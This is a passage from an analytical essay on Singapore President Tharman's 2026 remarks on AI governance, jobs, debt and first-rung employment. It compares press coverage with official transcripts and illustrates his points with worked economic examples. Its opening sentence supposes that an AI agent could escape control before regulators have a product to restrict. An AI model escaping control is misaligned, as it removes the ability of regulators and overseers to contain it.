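The exemption leaves Europe without leverage where Tharman most needs it, because an AI agent can escape control before there is a product that a regulator can threaten to keep off the market. For products on sale, the Act does set terms for American companies without waiting for the US government to act, which is the kind of role he had in mind for Europe.

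Television viewers would have found his reply to Bremmer less convincing than readers of the Istana text did, because the broadcast leaves out the Singapore conference, the absence of pushback and Europe's leverage. In the Istana text, the major powers have "got to be at the table", with everyone else contributing, whereas in the broadcast it is the small and medium-sized countries that have to be there.

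### What the press reported

*At Davos, Singapore's Tharman calls for US-China rivalry to 'benefit' world* (Lim and Iau, South China Morning Post) accurately conveys his main argument, that the rivalry could help the world if both powers show restraint. It differs from the Istana's panel transcript in two places.

Lim and Iau list "nuclear technology and artificial intelligence" as areas for restraint. In the panel transcript, Tharman names only uncontrolled AI. He discussed nuclear weapons with Bremmer the same day, chiefly the danger of AI-driven nuclear war, so the addition of nuclear technology is consistent with his views.

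They also report him saying that the world is now multipolar, meaning that several powers share influence. This is harder to reconcile with his other remarks. In the transcript he warns against expecting that multipolarity "will suddenly appear and sort out the problems in the world", and says it could bring more instability. He told Bremmer that the world is "certainly" not in transition to multipolarity, and in the Istana's *Transcript of speech by President Tharman at Columbia University World Leaders Forum* he says it is "not yet" truly multipolar. Zhao attributes to De Croo the view that the world is becoming multipolar, so the reporters may have confused the two speakers. But the Istana's text of the session is incomplete, and Tharman could have said something closer to their wording in a passage it omits. Only the recording could show whether either difference is an error.

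The Straits Times (2026) report of the interview leads with Singapore's early exposure to AI rather than Tharman's proposals for governing it. Commentary on those proposals appears scarce. *Davos 26 making sense of a new world order*, from the Canadian bank RBC, praises his "sage advice", but that advice is about how governments should invest.

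## 2026: sharing the gains from AI and protecting first jobs

In one more Davos session on 21 January 2026, "A Coming Jobs Challenge in Emerging Markets?", Tharman and Ajay Banga of the World Bank returned to the shortage of jobs in developing countries. According to NL4WorldBank's *REPLAY* (2026), a brief panel followed with ministers from Nigeria and Sri Lanka and business leaders from Infosys, an Indian IT company, and Petronas, a Malaysian energy company. The ministers were Wale Edun, Nigeria's finance minister, and Harini Amarasuriya, Sri Lanka's prime minister, according to the World Economic Forum's *All videos* page.

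### Factories and "small AI"

Tharman said that robotics and AI limit the jobs manufacturing can provide but do not eliminate them. He saw opportunities in renewable energy and in production that is moving out of China.

Automation limits factory jobs partly by making low wages less of an advantage. Suppose a product costs $100 to make in a rich country, of which $30 is wages. A country that pays a fifth as much, with equally productive workers, can make it for $24 less. If robots cut the wage bill to $5, the poorer country saves only $4, and shipping may cost more than that.

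Factories leaving China are still an opportunity, because companies that want to avoid Chinese wages or American tariffs have to produce elsewhere. But many countries are competing for them, and a company building a new plant can install robots from the start. Renewable energy offers some protection from foreign competition, since workers have to install solar panels where they will be used. But much of that work ends once the panels are running, and Chinese firms make most of them.

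Banga argued for using "small AI", the kind of phone-based tool that the World Bank's 2026 report favours, to help health workers and teachers as well as farmers. The Bank's *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026) suggests that developing countries may gain more from such tools than from frontier models, the largest and most capable systems. The Bank's summary of a later talk by Banga, *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, adds logistics and small-business finance to the uses.

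Banga gave a fuller example in October, reported in the Straits Times article *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026). The Bank is working with Google on a platform in India that connects small farmers to better seeds, fertiliser, insurance and credit, and helps them sell at better prices. Even a farmer who cannot read can use it to find the right insecticide by pointing a phone at a diseased plant.

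Such a tool complements the farmer's labour, but it may not create jobs or even raise incomes. If one farmer saves enough of her crop to sell 10% more, she earns about 10% more. If every farmer in the region does the same and the price falls by 15%, each earns 6.5% less, although food is cheaper for everyone else. Access to distant buyers would help, because extra supply from one region hardly affects the price in a large market.

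So far, AI seems to favour a different group of workers. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, a panel outline that draws on the Bank's October 2025 report on South Asia, says AI would affect the region's workforce only moderately, because so many people do agricultural, manual or low-skill work. The 15% of workers whose jobs AI strongly complements could become substantially more productive, but they tend to be highly educated and experienced. Banga's argument is compatible with this, since small AI is an attempt to reach the other workers, but he is relying on tools that have not yet been shown to provide work for large numbers of people.

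### AI as "a plus"

Tharman discussed richer economies in his GZERO interview the same day. Ian Bremmer said that AI "diffusion", or how widely people use it, had reached 60% in Singapore, and asked what the country was already seeing. According to the Istana text, Tharman answered that the most exposed economies will face the challenge soonest, and that Singapore is used to this because it is small, open and dependent on technology. He said Singapore sees AI as a plus, "like every other form of productivity improvement". He said the real challenge was to spread that plus "up and down the workforce", and that "it's not obvious that we are going to succeed".

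The gains from higher productivity can go to customers, owners or workers. Suppose an accounting firm's software lets 20 accountants do their work in half the time. The firm could lower its fees, keep the savings as profit, raise pay or shorten the working week. It could also dismiss ten of the accountants. Output per hour doubles in every case, so a government that looked only at productivity could not tell who had benefited.

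Georgieva of the IMF sounded more alarmed at the same Davos meeting, comparing AI's effect on the labour market to a tsunami. The two views are compatible, since a technology can enrich a country while ruining the careers of many people in it. But "like every other form of productivity improvement" is milder than Tharman's 2025 description of AI as a much more powerful disruptor than earlier technologies. Likening AI to other productivity improvements suggests that methods that worked before will work again, which is less certain if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

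He said one difference this time is that the people who need investment are "a large middle layer of the workforce", white-collar workers. Some could learn to work with AI or find roles that complement it, and others could meet growing demand in fields such as healthcare. An office worker who learns to use AI may keep her employer and her salary, while one who becomes a nurse needs years of training and may start on lower pay.

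Singapore helps them mainly through SkillsFuture, its national programme for training people throughout their working lives. Tharman chaired the council that led the programme when it began. In September 2025, he highlighted two newer schemes, according to NTUC, Singapore's trade union federation. The SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme gives citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 of credit for courses, and the Jobseeker Support Scheme pays people who have lost their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work.

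These schemes address two obstacles to retraining, the cost of a course and the loss of income. They do not require employers to hire people who retrain or to share profits. In the interview, Tharman did not mention taxes or wage subsidies, which would spread the gains more directly. He argued that if a country builds up people's capabilities, "something works out" for them and for the economy. In the GZERO World broadcast, he added that this is "something on the supply side", meaning that it improves what workers can offer and does not depend on predicting which jobs employers will have. That approach is reasonable in Singapore, where vacancies outnumber jobseekers, but less likely to work where jobs are scarce.

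It is unclear how far his doubt applied to Singapore. He had just said that sharing the gains would be a challenge "everywhere in the world", so by "we" he could have meant everyone. A moment later he said Singapore could "do that well" when it came to investing in white-collar workers, because it is "part of our economic psyche". He may have been confident about the training but unsure whether the gains would spread.

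On the panel "Who Brokers Trust Now?", Tharman argued that domestic policy had failed the people who lost out from globalisation, according to the Istana transcript. This helps explain why he put so much weight on policy at home. If he is right, a country can accept a disruptive change, including AI, and still look after those it harms. But the history of trade also gives reason for doubt. Trade made many countries richer, and their governments could have used more of the gains to help displaced workers, but the people who had gained often had little reason to vote for that help.

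### How the coverage treated his doubt

The Straits Times wrote that spreading the gains "will not be easy", in an article that Cebu Daily News reprinted as *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026). This wording conveys the difficulty but little of Tharman's doubt, since he had said that success was not obvious. The article then quoted his confident line about Singapore's economic psyche word for word.

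It also misreported his view of industrial policy, saying that he urged countries to focus on capabilities "rather than industrial policy". In the Istana text, he told them to focus on capabilities "even if not by way of traditional industrial policy", which allows for both. The difference matters because he had said in 2024 that industrial policy can succeed if social policy accompanies it.

GZERO World's television broadcast included Tharman's doubt in full but cut the passages on white-collar workers and SkillsFuture, along with the line about Singapore's psyche. These cuts removed most of his answer to that doubt.

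The three written summaries were more optimistic, and none mentions that he thought the effort might fail. GZERO Media (2026) introduced a clip from the interview by saying that Singapore sees AI "not as a threat to its workforce, but an opportunity", and recast his doubt as "the real test". It also attributed to him the idea that AI is "a people transformation", a phrase that appears in neither the broadcast captions nor the Istana text. Its summary of the whole episode says Singapore is "proactively preparing" its workforce, and on its podcast page GZERO Media hopes that white-collar workers will "adapt and thrive".

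The claim that AI is not a threat has a basis in what he said. In the broadcast captions, he suggests thinking about AI "not as a threat from a new technology", and the clip page quotes the same words. The Istana's version reads "not just as a threat". The captions are probably closer to his spoken words, and the Istana may have added "just" to clarify his meaning. The Istana's wording fits the rest of the interview better, since he also spoke of guarding against AI's worst risks.

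### Debt and growth in October 2026

Tharman's view developed after the January meeting in Davos. In *Overcoming Today's Odds* (2026), a speech at a World Bank conference in Rome in March, he said it was "too early to say" whether AI would displace more jobs than it created. He also called the odds against creating enough jobs in the developing world "steep".

On 7 October he discussed public debt with Georgieva at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. *Tharman, IMF chief warn of structural risks from global public debt* (See, 2026) reports that he thought AI-driven growth might not solve the problem of high debt relative to the size of the economy. Both warned that governments can no longer count on growth comfortably outpacing the cost of their debt.

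A government's debt ratio is its debt divided by a year's economic output. Interest on the debt raises the ratio, while economic growth lowers it. If a government's debt equals a year's output and its taxes cover all its spending except interest, then with interest at 4% and growth at 3%, the ratio rises from 100% to about 101% in a year. If AI lifts growth to 4.5%, the ratio instead falls to about 99.5%. But if the government also runs a deficit of 3% of output before interest, the ratio rises to about 102.5% even with the faster growth.

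AI could also weaken public finances. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres may push up interest rates, and if AI moves income from wages to profits, governments that rely on taxing wages will collect less. A very large increase in growth could still outweigh these effects. Tharman's doubt is therefore about how much growth a government should count on. He also had a political reason for doubt. He said that polarised voters press leaders to avoid unpopular decisions on taxes and spending, and that leaders will not make them "until they have no choice".

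In 2024 he had listed AI among the reasons governments would need more money, and by October 2026 he also doubted that AI would provide that money.

### "A whole new era"

Five days later Tharman joined Banga and Georgieva at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, for a panel listed in the Istana's *Newsroom* as "Small AI: More and Better Jobs". "This is not a one-off shock. This is a whole new era," he said, Tham reported. He argued that growth remains essential but no longer creates enough good jobs, and cited China and India, where growth is healthy but job creation is weak. He expected AI to widen the gap between growth and job creation if countries were passive.

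Singapore's government had reached a similar conclusion about its own economy in January. The *Economic Strategy Review (ESR) Mid-term Update* (gov.sg, 2026), published nine days after his Davos interview, said that Singapore could "no longer assume good jobs automatically come with growth".

His most urgent concern in Bangkok was "first-rung" employment, the entry-level jobs in which graduates gain experience. He wanted governments to give companies incentives to hire fresh graduates. Governments had done this during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, and he thought such support might now have to become permanent. A graduate who waits a year for a job also competes with the next year's graduates, and he said young people in this position lose skills, "intangible aptitudes" and trust in the future.

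There is a good economic argument for his proposal. Beginners often cost a company more than they produce, and once they become useful they may leave for a competitor. Companies have accepted this partly because beginners also did routine work that somebody had to do. If AI does that work, each company has more reason to hire only experienced people, who will become scarce if no company trains beginners.

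He also wanted students to work during their education, through internships or a "dual" model in which they spend serious time in a firm. AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026) quotes him calling for "humility in education planning", because some fields need deep expertise and others a breadth of disciplines. He welcomed "one-person companies", which use AI to reach customers and find expertise cheaply. In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, an alliance gives these companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. Some may go on to hire people. But their founders have no employer to pay into social security or keep paying them when they are ill. In 2025, Tharman had wanted to reduce this kind of insecurity for informal workers.

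Much of this repeats his Davos remarks. He had criticised overly academic universities in 2025, and his comment in Bangkok that "the future is fuzzy" is close to his view in 2024 that nobody can bet on specific skills. He still worried about the middle of the workforce, warning of a "K-shaped" economy in which some people rise while automation displaces many in the middle.

At Davos in January, Tharman had spoken of training people who already had careers, so that they would have more to offer employers. The main change in Bangkok was that he wanted governments to influence employers directly, so that people without careers could start one. This partly answers the objection that training does not create vacancies. He also went from describing AI as one more productivity gain to describing it as a new era, though some of that change in tone may reflect the occasion. Bremmer had asked him about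 Singapore, while in Bangkok he was addressing finance ministers and central bankers from countries with far fewer resources.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Tharman said in Bangkok that companies were already hiring fewer graduates for first jobs. According to AsiaOne, he said this was clearest in technology companies but was becoming clear "across the board in the US and elsewhere". He added that American demand for graduates had fallen for the first time in a century and that their wage advantage over other workers had shrunk significantly.

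In his claim about a century, Tharman probably meant long-run demand for graduates relative to other workers. He cannot have meant simply the number of graduates hired, because American companies also cut graduate recruitment in ordinary recessions, such as the one in 2009. Economists estimate relative demand from both the wages and the numbers of each group, because graduates' wage advantage can shrink either when employers want fewer of them or when universities produce more.

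Even if the fall in demand is real, AI may not be the main cause. Tharman saw the clearest evidence in the technology sector, but companies there hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which could also explain the fall. A better test would compare beginners with experienced workers in the same occupation and company. If AI is replacing beginners' tasks, their employment should fall while employment among experienced colleagues holds up.

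Singapore's figures do not show the decline he described. On 3 March 2026, the Ministry of Manpower (2026) said the market for fresh graduates "remains resilient, at least for now". More than eight in ten 2025 university graduates had found work by December, a share similar to the previous year's. Vacancies outnumbered jobseekers, and over 40% of the openings were entry-level professional, managerial or technical roles that would suit young graduates.

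This matters because Singapore uses AI so widely that it should have been among the first places to lose first jobs if widespread use were enough to eliminate them quickly. But the figures are more than seven months older than his Bangkok remarks. They also do not show how many graduates had settled for part-time work or jobs that did not need a degree, and comparing only two years could miss a slow decline. His warning is plausible as a forecast for Singapore, but these figures do not support it as a description of the country in early 2026.

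Singapore's government was already acting on the risk. In 2025 it introduced the Graduate Industry Traineeships scheme for fresh graduates, with a parallel scheme in the public sector. Tharman later recommended a similar approach to other countries.

Subsidies for first jobs can be expensive when most graduates would find work anyway. Suppose companies would hire 80 out of 100 graduates without help, and a subsidy of $10,000 per hire raises the number to 90. The government spends $900,000 for ten additional jobs, or $90,000 each. Some companies might also hire a subsidised graduate in place of an older worker. A permanent scheme would need funding every year, which is harder to reconcile with the warning about deficits he had given five days earlier. The government could save money by subsidising only graduates who have been out of work for several months, but by then they would already have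 suffered some of the harm he wants to prevent.
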